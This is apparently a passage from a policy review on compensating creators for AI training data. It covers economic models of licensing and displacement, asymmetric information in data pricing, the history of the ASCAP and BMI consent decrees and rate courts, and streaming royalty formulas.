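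More competition among developers would help creators if prices are low because one developer dominates, but it would help much less if they are low because copying is cheap. Vincent and colleagues don't model how many creators would join or what a joint seller would charge, and in Peukert's model, owners who bargain as one can charge far too much. Vincent and colleagues also doubt that ordinary regulation will work, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. That influence could also stop governments from granting the safe harbours.

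### Paid for data, but out of customers

Farboodi and colleagues worry that creators earn too little from licences. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) that creators can earn more from a licence and still lose their customers.

In one model, customers of a platform like Shutterstock or Adobe Stock can buy a photographer's picture or ask an AI trained on the photographers' work to make one. Two creators sell work of quality q_L and q_H, where q_L is lower. Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator at one end and the stronger at the other. Customers value a creator's work less the further along the line they are from that creator. The AI can match any taste, and its quality is a base level plus the average of the two creators' qualities.

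The platform first decides whether to offer AI and whether to pay for training data. It then sets one price, P, for the work of both creators and another, P_AI, for AI work. The creators then decide whether to stay, and customers choose last. Each creator keeps a share α of her own sales and pays a cost φq to remain on the platform. If she leaves, she takes her data and the AI gets worse.

The platform charges customers everything the AI is worth to them, so buying AI work leaves them no better off than buying nothing. A customer at distance x from the weaker creator therefore buys her work only if q_L − x − P is at least zero, which gives her sales of q_L − P. If the platform doesn't pay for data, she stays only if her share of those sales covers her cost:

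αP(q_L − P) ≥ φq_L

The platform keeps all the AI revenue but only part of the revenue from creators' work, so it would like to push customers towards AI by raising P. It can't go too far without losing her data, and the highest price it can charge is:

P = [q_L + √(q_L² − 4φq_L/α)] / 2

With compensation, the platform also gives the creators a share α of AI revenue, which they split equally. The condition for staying becomes:

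α(P·D_L + ½P_AI·D_AI) ≥ φq_L

D_L is the number of customers who buy from the weaker creator, and D_AI is the number who buy from the AI. The second term can cover her cost even if D_L is zero, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with two creators of quality 0.4 and 0.7, a 30% share for creators and a base AI quality of zero. The table scales their case to 1,000 customers and values one unit of quality at $100. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $516 and the stronger one $902. The AI is worth $55 to every customer.

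| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | – | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI sales | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's profit | $516 | $0 | $7,116 |
| Stronger creator's profit | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
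| Customers' gain | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |

Without payment for data, the weaker creator makes 49 sales at $35.10, and her 30% share exactly covers her $516 cost. With payment, she sells nothing and receives $7,631 from AI revenue, nearly fifteen times her cost. The AI has the same quality and price in both cases. Customers lose because the platform raises the price of human work, which pushes most of them to an AI product priced at what it is worth to them. The combined gain to everyone still rises by about 5%, because the AI suits people's tastes better.

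The platform earns less when it pays creators, so at these costs it would pay only if the law required it. As the AI improves, a platform that doesn't pay raises the price of the AI, and the creators' sales don't change. A platform that pays also keeps raising the price of human work, and once the AI is as good as the stronger creator's work, neither creator has any customers.

### When the result holds

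The most important assumption is that creators can withdraw their data. Luo and colleagues recognise that this fits renewable licences, or platforms that need new work, better than permanent rights to old work. If the platform in the example could keep using the data for free after the creators left, it would have no reason to protect their sales. It would earn $55 from each sale of the AI, but at most $49 from its 70% share of the stronger creator's best possible price. It would therefore sell only AI, and both creators would earn nothing. If the law then made it pay creators 30% of AI revenue, the stronger creator would regain 75 customers, so payment under permanent rights would reduce displacement slightly.

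The model also applies only when the platform controls the price of human work. A stock photo site does, and a music or video service that sold AI work next to human work could. OpenAI has a contract with News Corp but doesn't set the price of a subscription to The Wall Street Journal. The model therefore doesn't apply to most of the best-known licensing deals.

The single price for both creators matters less. If the platform could price their work separately and didn't pay for data, it would also raise the stronger creator's price until she barely covered her costs. She would make 46 sales, and the two creators together would make 95. If the platform paid for data, total sales would still fall to 75, and the stronger creator would make all of them.

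Luo and colleagues test two other assumptions. If customers find the AI hard to direct, its value to them falls, but in the example the weaker creator gets customers back only when it falls by more than about $36 of the $55. Dividing the money according to each creator's contribution to AI quality, instead of equally, cuts the weaker creator's payment from $7,631 to $5,550 and doesn't bring her any customers.

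The model leaves open whether the creators would make anything new, because it treats the quality and amount of their work as fixed. The payment keeps the weaker creator on the platform, but an equal share of AI revenue doesn't depend on how good her next picture is, so it gives her little reason to improve it.

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by tying payment to individual new works. In the paper, creators on a platform can make something by hand, at a cost, or generate something with AI for free. AI users can't control what they get, so AI produces too much on some subjects and too little on others. The platform can't tell how anyone made a work, but it can see the subject and how much similar work it already has. The paper shows that a bonus based on this information can lead more people to make valuable work by hand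 and can also raise the platform's profit.

Luo and colleagues assume that customers get exactly what they want from AI, while Chaimanowong assumes that creators get a random result. AI tools have become easier to direct, which favours the first assumption and weakens the case for the bonus. Chaimanowong's warning about paying by volume holds under either assumption. Shutterstock shares its licensing income according to how much each person contributed, and a platform that does this without reliable AI detection gives people a reason to upload large amounts of AI work.

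### When the buyer knows more than the seller

A developer can train small models on a sample of a dataset and measure how much they improve, but a publisher or forum usually can't. He, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy*, call the result a "verification trap". The buyer knows more than the seller, which is the reverse of the problem in the used-car market.

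In the simplest version of the model, a dataset is either good or poor. The developer knows which, but the seller has only an unreliable hint. The developer makes one offer, which the seller can accept or refuse. Because the seller will accept any offer that covers the cost of preparing and transferring the data, the developer offers just that much, whatever the quality. The seller therefore learns nothing about quality from the price, and the developer keeps the whole gain.

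In another version, sellers ask the price they expect their data to be worth. Suppose good data is worth 100 and poor data 20, half of all datasets are good, and each seller's hint about quality is right three times out of four. A seller with a favourable hint asks 80, and one with an unfavourable hint asks 40. The developer buys only good datasets, at an average price of 70. One dataset in eight is what He and colleagues call a "hidden gem", worth 100 but on sale for 40, so the developer can expect to find twelve or thirteen among a hundred sellers.

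But a seller who understood the developer's position wouldn't ask for 40. The developer accepts that price only when the data is good, and then it would also pay 100. If a sale costs the seller 10, asking 40 after an unfavourable hint brings an expected profit of 7.5, while asking 100 brings 22.5. The gems exist in this example only because sellers price naively. He and colleagues later let quality take many levels and let sellers choose the most profitable price. The developer still gains, because a seller can't match one price to a quality that only the developer can see. They also report that the advantage remains when testing data is costly and when the two sides bargain.

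It also matters here that there is only one buyer. If two developers that had tested the same good dataset bid for exclusive use of it, they would push the price up towards 100 and reveal its quality to the seller. If each wanted only a non-exclusive licence, neither would need to outbid the other.

He and colleagues defend the assumption of one buyer with an economic model of the AI market. In it, workers use AI to solve problems they couldn't solve alone, which brings everyone less skilled than the AI up to the same level. These workers all prefer whichever AI offers the most capability for its price, so a slightly better one can undercut its rival and take them all. This hasn't happened so far, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sell competing AI models.

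Their most useful result for owners is that the value of good data depends on how capable a model the developer wants to build. Suppose ordinary web text is free and better data is twice as efficient in the formula they use for training. A model that solves 75% of tasks needs three units of computing with web text and one with the better data, so the developer would pay at most the price of two units of computing for the data. A model that solves 99% needs 99 units with web text and 9 with the better data, so the maximum rises to the price of 90 units. This could explain why developers scrape ordinary text and pay heavily for specialist material. The exact figures depend on the formula and on the assumption that a developer uses only one source of data throughout training.

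A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a high price, because the developer's advantage also grows with the value of the data. He and colleagues therefore recommend independent quality certification and public tests, so that sellers know how good their data is. This seems more practical than an intermediary that has to know every creator's costs and originality, since a testing service only has to run experiments that developers already run.

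They also warn that low prices may reduce the supply of good data in the long run. Their model doesn't test this, because the datasets already exist when bargaining begins. A price that covers only the cost of transferring data doesn't repay the cost of making it, so it would discourage anyone who produced data mainly to sell it to AI companies. A newspaper or a forum that produces its text for other reasons would lose possible income, but might publish as much as before.

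## Does pooled licensing create market power or contain it: ASCAP and BMI

Farboodi and colleagues want creators to sell through one intermediary, and Vincent and colleagues want governments to protect creators who sell jointly from antitrust law. American songwriters have sold performance rights jointly since they founded ASCAP in 1914, and ASCAP has operated under a consent decree since 1941. Their experience is the longest test of how a pool affects prices and the companies that buy from it.

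### From songwriter to radio station

A songwriter usually signs with a music publisher, which manages the song for a share of its income. The songwriter and publisher both join a collecting society and give it the right to license public performances, such as radio broadcasts, streams and a covers band in a bar. The society sells a radio station a blanket licence for a percentage of the station's revenue, tracks what stations play, and pays its members after deducting its costs. These licences don't cover the recording, which has a separate copyright that normally belongs to a record label.

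ASCAP had nearly 500,000 members in 2014, and one committee negotiates for about 10,000 American commercial radio stations. If every member signed a contract with every station, they would need about five billion contracts. Through ASCAP they need about 510,000, because each member and each station signs once. A blanket licence also lets a station play anything in the catalogue without checking who owns it or risking damages of up to $150,000 a song. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Issues Related to Performing Rights Organizations* describes blanket licences as more efficient than song-by-song licensing for businesses, songwriters and publishers.

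But a blanket fee ends price competition between songs. Playing one more song costs the station nothing, so a songwriter can't win airplay by charging less. The internet radio service Pandora had no reason even to find out which songs belonged to Sony while it had an ASCAP licence, as Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York noted in *In re Petition of Pandora Media, Inc.* (2014).

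Whether a pool makes music dearer depends on whether users could do without some of it. Two songs that suit the same slot compete, and selling them at one joint price removes the competition. Whole catalogues are different, because a station that plays current hits needs a licence from every society. The economist Augustin Cournot showed in 1838 that separate sellers of things a buyer needs together charge more in total than a single seller would. Suppose that when the licences cost P altogether, the share of possible users who buy them is 1 − P. A single society earns most by setting P at 1/2. If n societies each control songs that every user needs, each chooses its own price without regard to the others' income, and the total becomes:

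P = n / (n + 1)

With four societies, the total price rises to 0.8 and the share of users who buy falls from 50% to 20%. The societies' combined income also falls, from 0.25 to 0.16. A pool therefore lowers the price of works that users need together and raises the price of works that compete, and music involves both kinds.

### What each step of regulation changed

In the 1930s radio stations complained that ASCAP controlled nearly all the music they needed. In 1939 they founded a rival society, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and signed up songwriters whom ASCAP had excluded, including many in country music and early rhythm and blues. The stations then played no ASCAP songs for most of 1941. *Antitrust Regulation of Copyright Markets* (Noti-Victor and Tang, 2024) recounts that the Justice Department accused both societies of running illegal copyright pools, and that both settled by consent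 decree that year. The decrees' main change was to bar both societies from taking exclusive rights from their members. This limited ASCAP's power as a seller and stopped the broadcasters from using BMI's catalogue to shut out new kinds of distributor.

The 1941 decree had no procedure for settling fee disputes between ASCAP and users. An amendment in 1950 gave any user the right to demand a licence and to have a federal judge in New York set the fee. BMI's users got the same right only in 1994.

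In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court considered whether a blanket licence was price-fixing. CBS, the television network, wanted to pay only for the music it used and argued that composers who sold at a joint price were a cartel. American law condemns most price-fixing automatically, without asking whether it did any harm, but the Court refused to apply that rule. It reasoned that a blanket licence is partly a new product, since no single composer can offer immediate use of millions of songs, and that selling it requires setting one price. Composers also remained free to deal with CBS directly. Courts therefore had to weigh the licence's benefits against its harms, and in 1980 an appeals court ruled for the societies because CBS could have licensed songs directly and had never seriously tried.

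The 2001 revision of ASCAP's decree gave more users an alternative to the blanket licence and simplified rate cases. It also widened the right to a licence that covers music all the way to the listener, so that ASCAP can't charge one company for sending out a programme and another for relaying it. Four duties matter most for a comparison with AI:

| Duty | What it means for a user |
|---|---|
| Non-exclusive rights | The user can go round the society and license a song from its publisher |
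| A licence for anyone who asks | The licence starts on the day of the request. After 60 days without agreement, the user can ask the rate court to set the fee, and the society has to prove that its price is reasonable |
| Equal terms | The society can't charge similar businesses different rates |
| Alternatives to the blanket licence | Broadcasters can pay only for the programmes that contain the society's music, and some other users can pay by segment |

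### The record of the rate courts

Noti-Victor and Tang found only sixteen cases in which a rate court had to set a fee, twelve for ASCAP and four for BMI. They infer that the prospect of a court-set fee leads both sides to settle. The judge chose the music user's proposed fee or one close to it in just under 40% of the cases, and a fee between the two sides' proposals in just under 30%. ASCAP or BMI got the fee it proposed in two cases, and redactions hide the outcome of two more.

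These figures slightly overstate the courts' sympathy for users. The list leaves out BMI's victory over Pandora in 2015. At least two of the cases were about whether the user owed anything at all, including one over whether a ringtone download counts as a performance. The societies also asked for very large sums in several cases, so a judge could reject their figure without setting a low price.

| Case | User's proposal | Society's proposal | Result |
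|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube and ASCAP, 2009 | $79,500 from launch in 2005 to the end of 2008 | $12 million for the same period | Interim fees of $1.61 million to March 2009, then $70,000 a month |
| MobiTV and ASCAP, 2010 | About $301,000 for 2003–2009 | $41 million for 2003–2011 | MobiTV's method |
| DMX and BMI, 2010 | $11.32 per location, with a floor fee | $41.81 per location | $18.91 per location, with a floor fee |

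MobiTV supplied television and music channels to mobile phone companies. ASCAP wanted a percentage of what the phone companies earned from their customers, which came to more than $54 billion. Judge Cote based the fee on what the phone companies paid for the programming, because the networks and data plans weren't the songwriters' work.

DMX, which supplies background music to shops and restaurants, had signed direct licences with many publishers and wanted the societies to charge it only for the rest. In its parallel case against ASCAP, it had licensed about half of its ASCAP music directly. The courts reduced its fees to reflect these licences. A publisher can then win business from the pool by offering a lower price, which an ordinary blanket licence prevents.

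### Pandora, ASCAP and BMI

Pandora chooses songs for each listener, who can't pick individual songs. From 2005 it paid ASCAP 1.85% of its revenue. By 2012 it was paying record labels about half of its revenue for recordings but only about 4% for the songs themselves. The largest publishers decided to negotiate with Pandora on their own, and in April 2011 ASCAP changed its rules to let members withdraw their digital rights while it continued to license the rest.

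EMI withdrew first and asked for the same 1.85%. Sony, which by 2012 also controlled EMI's songs and had 25–30% of the market, withdrew from January 2013 and asked for a higher rate. Pandora repeatedly asked for a list of Sony's songs so that it could remove them, or at least threaten to. Sony never answered, and ASCAP refused, though it could have produced the list in about a day. ASCAP's chief executive rejected a licence that his staff had negotiated with Pandora, after Sony threatened to sue and Universal urged him to hold out for more. Two weeks before its right to play Sony's songs was due to end, Pandora had no licence and no way to take the songs down. It signed with Sony, and Universal then demanded 50% more.

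Both deals were percentages of revenue for all music, which each publisher would receive in proportion to its share. ASCAP had about 45.6% of the market, so its equivalent rate is 0.456 times the rate for all music:

| Licence or proposal | Rate for all music | Equivalent ASCAP rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | About 3.7% | 1.70% |
| Pandora's old ASCAP rate, and EMI | About 4% | 1.85% |
| Sony, 2013 | 5% | 2.28% |
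| ASCAP's request for 2013 | About 5.5% | 2.50% |
| ASCAP's request for 2014 and 2015 | About 6.6% | 3.00% |
| Universal, second half of 2013 | 7.5% | 3.42% |

Pandora had asked the rate court for the radio rate, and had bought a radio station in South Dakota to strengthen its claim. In March 2014 Judge Cote set the rate at 1.85% for all five years from 2011 to 2015. She found that Pandora had been compelled to sign with Sony, so the price in that deal couldn't represent a fair market. She also found that ASCAP, Sony and Universal had not behaved like competitors.

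Judge Louis Stanton, who ran BMI's rate court, used the same two deals and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. Pandora Media, Inc* (2015), he thought Pandora had signed because it would have lost a great deal of revenue without the songs, not because of the threat of lawsuits. He gave BMI the 2.5% it had asked for, up from 1.75%. At that rate, Pandora owed BMI over a third more than it owed ASCAP for a catalogue of about the same size.

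Courts that base rates on market prices have to decide whether those prices came from a working market, and either view was reasonable here. Pandora could substitute songs more easily than on-demand services, which let listeners choose, and it used only about a million compositions when those services needed roughly twenty times as many. But it could hardly have gone long without Sony's songs, even with a list of them. In 2018 Congress changed the procedure so that each new rate case goes to a randomly chosen judge.

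The publishers lost the dispute over partial withdrawal. The U.S. Department of Justice (2015) told the appeals court that the decree doesn't let ASCAP accept only part of a member's performance rights. In May 2015 the court agreed and upheld the 1.85% rate. Publishers were "all in or all out", as Complete Music Update put it. Sony and Universal stayed in. They had wanted ASCAP to keep dealing with the thousands of small users they lacked the staff to track.

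### SESAC, GMR and the newer societies

The decrees bind only ASCAP and BMI, which together cover more than 90% of the songs available for licensing in the United States. SESAC (founded in 1930) and Global Music Rights (GMR, founded in 2013) can refuse a licence or charge whatever a user will pay. Noti-Victor and Tang report that both have faced antitrust suits over take-it-or-leave-it prices. SESAC settled with television and radio stations by agreeing to arbitrate its fees, so private lawsuits created a rough equivalent of the rate court.

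A society with a few per cent of the market can overcharge partly because songs often have several writers who belong to different societies. The Justice Department said in 2016 that an ASCAP or BMI licence should cover the whole of any song in the catalogue, but the courts rejected that reading for BMI. The industry practice is for each society to license only its members' share, so a station needs permission from each writer's society. Small fees are also rarely worth contesting. Cote gave little weight to Pandora's SESAC licence partly because a user has less reason to resist a small society.

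Two newer societies, AllTrack and Pro Music Rights, have since entered the market. In *Copyright Office Commences an Inquiry into the Proliferation of Performing Rights Organizations*, Oxenford (2025) writes that most countries have a single society and that the American number has recently doubled. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025) summarised more than 5,000 comments in a letter to Congress. Television stations said they had to pay a fourth fee for the same songs when a fourth society recruited members from the other three. Hotels complained that the older societies had not reduced their prices to reflect what they had lost. ASCAP answered that users now pay market value for rights they used to get too cheaply. Both accounts fit Cournot's prediction that the total price rises as the number of necessary sellers grows.

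The Justice Department has reviewed the decrees twice in recent years and left them in place both times, in 2016 and in January 2021. Makan Delrahim, the antitrust chief during the second review, had said that a free market should be the default. The Copyright Office took no position on the new societies, but repeated that it disfavours statutory licences unless the market can't work.

### Do the decrees hold down songwriters' pay?

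Songwriters, publishers and the societies argue that regulation devalues their property, and more than 4,600 ASCAP members sent the Copyright Office nearly identical comments. Their best evidence is that Sony and Universal both got higher rates from Pandora when they bargained outside the consent decree. Apple's 2013 licences for its own radio service set a rate of 10% for all songs, or about 4.6% for a catalogue of ASCAP's size. Songwriters also point to the much larger sums that services pay for recordings.

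The comparison with recordings is weaker than it looks because another public body, the Copyright Royalty Board, had set the recording rates for internet radio. The difference between 50% and 4% therefore came largely from two different regulators. The direct deals are also ambiguous. EMI could set its own price but chose the regulated rate. SESAC, which is not under a decree, charged Pandora less than Sony did after Cote adjusted for market share. Sony and Universal together had about half of the market, and their higher prices may reflect market power more than the value of the songs.

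ASCAP alone paid its members $1.696 billion in 2024, according to the Copyright Alliance (2025), which suggests that songwriters as a group can still earn substantial income under regulation. What they would earn without the consent decrees depends on what replaced them. If thousands of songwriters had to compete on price, most would probably earn less than they do now, because many songs can fill the same slot. If ASCAP could charge what it liked, as an unrestrained cartel would, they would probably earn more. The total also doesn't show how the money is divided, and most members could receive very little.

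### A pool with a few large buyers

The Pandora cases, in which a few publishers faced a large digital service, are a closer match for AI than bars and radio stations are. Bars and radio stations are a poor model because they were among thousands of small buyers that no publisher could police, whereas a handful of AI developers account for most of the spending.

Each developer would still save as much from a pool as a radio station does, since it would sign one contract instead of thousands. But almost all of the saving would come from small owners, because developers have already negotiated directly with large ones such as News Corp and Condé Nast. Large catalogues of text also compete with one another in general training, because a developer can leave any one of them out. Cournot's argument for a pool therefore doesn't apply to them, and a joint price would mainly reduce competition. The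 argument fits retrieval better, where an AI product may need several newspapers' current reporting to answer well.

#### Entry by small developers

For a new company, the most valuable part of the decrees is the right to start using works at once and settle the price later. YouTube ran for four years before a judge set even an interim fee, and ASCAP could not shut it down during that time. But when Ross asked Thomson Reuters for a licence, Thomson Reuters refused. A pool that had to license anyone would have protected a start-up from such a refusal, provided the copyright owner belonged to the pool.

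The right is less useful if enforcing it costs too much. Pandora's trial against ASCAP lasted three weeks and involved seven expert witnesses, and the BMI trial took five weeks. Radio stations share the cost through their committee, and small developers would probably need to do the same. The duty to offer equal terms would help, since a start-up could claim the rate a larger company had won if it showed that the two were similar. Pandora failed to show that it was similar enough to radio stations to get their rate, which was only 0.15 percentage points lower.

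The history of music licensing can't prove that the decrees caused new services to appear, because every American music service since 1950 has had the same rights. It does show that a compulsory, regulated licence hasn't prevented entry.

#### Fees

The rate courts have kept fees for songs to a few per cent of revenue, even for services that sell only music. A judge who followed *MobiTV* would exclude the value an AI developer adds through engineering and computing, which would suggest a low rate for AI too. Peukert's best royalty, about half of AI sales, is far above any rate these courts have set but close to what Pandora paid for recordings, so the choice of regulator and method matters at least as much as the decision to regulate.

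Rate courts also need comparable deals, but the AI deals signed so far mix training with access and retrieval. A rich buyer's licence can also raise its rivals' fees. ASCAP cited Apple's deals against Pandora, and Cote dismissed them because Apple used radio to support its other businesses. Stanton, however, counted Apple's deal with BMI among those that confirmed the 2.5% rate. Lemley and Noti-Victor fear something similar for AI, that a court could treat a fee Google or OpenAI can easily afford as the market price for everyone. Noti-Victor co-wrote both papers. Nothing suggests that Apple paid more to hurt Pandora.

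#### Owners outside the pool

ASCAP kept Sony and Universal because leaving altogether would have meant having to license bars and restaurants themselves. A newspaper group or a large book publisher has no such reason to stay in an AI pool, since it could sign with five or six developers and ignore the rest. The "all in or all out" rule that protected Pandora would therefore probably drive the largest owners out of an AI pool and leave it with the small ones.

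An AI pool might do better to allow the partial withdrawal that the courts refused Sony. Owners could then deal directly with the largest developers while the pool licensed everyone else at regulated rates. Small developers would have access to the large catalogues but would lose it when they grew, as Pandora nearly did. Pandora could in principle have deleted Sony's songs, but a developer can't reliably remove one publisher's work from a trained model without retraining it. The pool's licence would therefore have to cover models already trained, or owners could wait until a model succeeded and then demand far more.

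When a pool is regulated and its competitors aren't, as with ASCAP and BMI versus SESAC and GMR, owners of the most sought-after work have a reason to leave, and users then pay both the new society and the old one. The effect should be smaller for general-purpose models, because a developer can do without the owners who leave. It could be large for music models, since a few companies own most of the recordings.

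An AI pool might be legal in the United States without a new exemption. A court following *BMI v. CBS* would weigh the pool's benefits and harms if members could still license their work on their own and developers had a realistic chance of dealing with them. Farboodi and colleagues' intermediary would have trouble meeting that condition, because it raises creators' pay only if enough of them refuse to deal separately. The decrees exist only because the government sued two societies that were already powerful. Noti-Victor and Tang want antitrust authorities to use similar settlements in other concentrated media markets, but the government would have no case to settle with an AI pool that had done nothing wrong. Congress would have to impose the duties, or the pool would have to accept them voluntarily.

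Developers could also set up a pool of their own, as the broadcasters did with BMI. In 1941 the broadcasters used a substitute catalogue to do without ASCAP for months, and ASCAP then accepted worse terms than it had demanded. AI developers have an even better substitute in text that is free to use. A developer-owned pool could pay songwriters and authors whom the big publishers neglect, as BMI did, but it would need the same ban on exclusive rights to keep its owners from denying the material to new competitors.

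## Who is paid from a shared pool: the record of music streaming

Rate courts decide what an American streaming service pays ASCAP and BMI for songs. But most streaming money goes to the owners of recordings, and the large record labels license their recordings directly to the services, without a collecting society or a judge. Services count every play and divide the money accordingly. AI licensing could end up with a similar mix of private deals and shared pools, but without play counts to divide the money.

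### Where a subscription goes

A streaming service keeps a percentage of what subscribers and advertisers pay and divides the rest between the owners of the recordings and the owners of the songs.

The Competition and Markets Authority's *Music and streaming* (2022) describes how streaming revenue was divided in the UK. In 2021 the services kept 32% and the record companies 37%. The remaining 31% went to artists, songwriters and music publishers, with artists getting a few percentage points more than songwriters. The services' share had risen from 26% in 2017, mostly out of the record companies' share.

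An artist's share of streaming income depends on the contract. The three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, had 73% of the UK market for streamed recordings. They paid their UK artists an average of 26.3% of the income from the artists' recordings. A distributor for artists who release their own music typically charges a fixed fee and passes on the rest of the income, but it pays no advance and does little promotion.

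Under a traditional contract, the label pays the artist an advance, then keeps the artist's royalties until they have covered the advance and most recording costs. In the authority's example, an artist with a 25% royalty and a million streams a month gets no royalty payments until the sixth year. Artists who never sell enough to cover the advance still keep it, so the label carries much of the risk. If a contract treats AI licence fees as ordinary royalties, the label would also keep the artist's share of those fees until the advance and recording costs were covered.

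Contracts have become more generous as artists have gained other ways to release music. The average royalty in the majors' new multi-track contracts rose from 19.7% in 2012 to 23.3% in 2021. Over the same period, the share of these contracts that gave the label the copyright permanently fell from 66% to 26%. The majors' UK spending on signing and recording artists more than doubled after inflation, to £235 million, so some of the money went into new recordings. But they spent less on marketing, and their combined spending on the two fell from 26% to 24% of revenue.

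### Spotify's figures

Spotify (2026) reports that it paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, about half of it for the work of independent artists and labels. Hellman (2026), Spotify's head of music, writes in *From $11B in 2025 Payouts to What We're Building for Artists* that the payouts were about two-thirds of the company's music revenue. Roughly $5 billion went to publishers and songwriters' societies over two years. That was nearly a quarter of all payouts, a much larger share than Pandora paid for songs in 2012.

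More than 13,800 artists each generated at least $100,000 on Spotify in 2025, counting everything Spotify paid to the holders of rights in their music. If that $100,000 came entirely from recordings, an artist on the majors' average UK royalty would be credited with about $26,000, before paying the producer and covering the advance. More than 1,500 artists generated over $1 million, including 80 who generated over $10 million. Together they account for at least $2.2 billion, or about a fifth of Spotify's total payouts. The artist ranked 100,000th generated $7,300, compared with about $350 for the artist at that rank in 2015.

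UK listening is even more concentrated. Research for the government's Intellectual Property Office found that the top 1% of artists received 78–80% of streams between 2014 and 2020. In a sample month in 2020, 77% of artists had fewer than 1,000 streams. The Competition and Markets Authority notes that other creative industries are similarly concentrated, as music was before streaming. Before the pandemic, the creators surveyed earned an average of 6% of their music income from streaming.

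### What a large catalogue buys

Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, calls the labels' direct licences to on-demand services by far the most lucrative in the music business. Labels don't need a collecting society for these licences because a few services bring in most of the money and log every stream automatically.

A leaked 2011 contract between Sony Music and Spotify shows the terms a major label could demand. Complete Music Update reported that Spotify agreed to pay Sony advances of $9 million in the first year and $16 million in the second, plus $17.5 million if Sony extended the contract for a third year. Spotify also guaranteed at least 0.225 cents a stream on its free service, rising to 0.25 cents if it missed its growth targets. A student article from George Washington University's law school describes a "most favoured nation"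 clause, under which no other label could get better advances than Sony.

Reports disagreed over who kept the advances. Engadget's *Spotify's deal with Sony reveals the high costs of streaming music* (2015) cited unnamed sources who said that advances usually stay with the label. The Trichordist's *Verge leak shows how Sony let Spotify get off cheap* (2015), from a site that campaigns for artists, replied that an advance is only a prepayment of royalties and that labels still owe artists their share. Whether artists lost out depends on how much Sony's recordings earned. If they earned more than the advance, Sony only got the money sooner. If they earned less, Sony had a surplus that wasn't tied to any particular recording, and artists would receive some of it only if Sony's contracts required that or Sony chose to share it.

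The majors also acquired shares in Spotify around the time of its launch. After Spotify went public in 2018, Warner sold its whole stake for $504 million and paid its artists royalties on the proceeds. Sony sold about half of its stake and shared some $250 million with its artists and the labels it distributes, including artists who had not yet earned back their advances. Universal still held its shares in late 2022.

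The Competition and Markets Authority found similar terms in later contracts, including guaranteed minimum payments, most favoured nation clauses, requirements to carry a major's entire catalogue, and promises that a major's share of some playlists would roughly match its share of streams. In 2021 services paid the majors an average of 42% more per stream than they paid other record companies, up from 31% in 2017. Those other companies include distributors for amateurs, so the gap with large independent labels is probably smaller. Apple says it pays every label the same 52%.

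The majors can get these terms because listeners expect a service to have everything. If Universal withdrew its catalogue from one service, that service would lose subscribers, while Universal's music would still be on the others. The majors could have similar bargaining power with AI music services, but news publishers have none with the developer of a general-purpose model.

Guaranteed minimums are also a fixed cost, which is harder for a new service to cover than for Spotify. Sony Music told the authority that it takes small stakes in new services partly because those services can't afford the financial guarantees. An AI start-up could also pay a publisher in shares, though the publisher would then have a financial interest in some of its customers.

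### Two formulas for the same money

Most services use a pro rata payout. If P is the money in the pool, n the number of times subscribers played a work, and N the number of times they played anything, the work earns:

P × n / N

A user-centric payout divides each subscriber's money separately. If a subscriber puts p into the pool and plays m tracks, x of them by a given artist, the artist earns this much from that subscriber:

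p × x / m

The artist's total is the sum over all subscribers.

Suppose two subscribers each put 7 into the pool. One plays a star 90 times, and the other plays a niche act 10 times. Under the pro rata formula, the star earns 14 × 90/100 = 12.60 and the niche act earns 1.40. So 5.60 of the second subscriber's 7 goes to the star, whom that subscriber never played. Under the user-centric formula, each act earns 7.

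Pro rata payment favours artists whose listeners play a lot of music, whether or not those artists are stars. If the star's fan had played 10 tracks and the niche fan 90, the niche act would have earned the 12.60. When everyone pays the same fee, an artist whose listeners play less than average gains from a switch to user-centric payment.

The pro rata formula also rewards fraud. Suppose someone opens a third account, adding 7 to the pool, and uses software to play one of their own tracks 900 times.

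| | Star | Niche act | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays | 90 | 10 | 900 |
| Pro rata payout | 1.89 | 0.21 | 18.90 |
| User-centric payout | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the service pays out two-thirds of its revenue, the account cost the fraudster 10.50. The fraudster makes a profit of 8.40 under pro rata but loses 3.50 under the user-centric formula. Cheap AI-generated music makes this kind of fraud easier, and Hellman says people are using it to flood services and divert royalties. User-centric payment wouldn't stop all fraud, since fraudsters could break into the accounts of people who rarely listen.

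*Revenue Sharing at Music Streaming Platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2025) derives each formula from its own set of mathematical axioms. Choosing a formula therefore means choosing between principles, such as counting each play equally or counting each subscriber equally.

### What a switch would change

The most detailed public figures come from *Music streaming* (2021), a study by the Centre national de la musique (CNM), France's public music agency. It recalculated a full year of French payments by the streaming service Deezer, which had about 2.5 million users a month in 2019. The 31% of users who listened most directed 69% of the royalties under pro rata, but would have directed 31% under the user-centric formula.

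The switch would barely change most artists' income. The ten most-played artists would lose 17.2% of their royalties, and those ranked between 11th and 10,000th would gain very little on average. Artists below 10,000th place would gain 5.2%, which is less than €10 a year each before the label takes its share. Adami's *Rémunération des artistes / étude user centric* (2021), a statement from a French performers' society, concluded that the switch would clearly not improve artists' pay.

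The switch would affect genres much more. Royalties would fall by 21% for rap and 19% for hip-hop, and rise by 24% for classical music and 22% for hard rock. The switch would also move money from new work to old work, raising the share of royalties that goes to tracks more than 18 months old from 48.9% to 52.1%. The five largest distributors would gain slightly too, because they own so much of the older music.

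Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, simulated the change using 890 million streams by 154,505 users. They also found that it would mainly reduce payments to rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. Both studies recalculated past payments, so neither can show whether artists or listeners would behave differently under the new rules.

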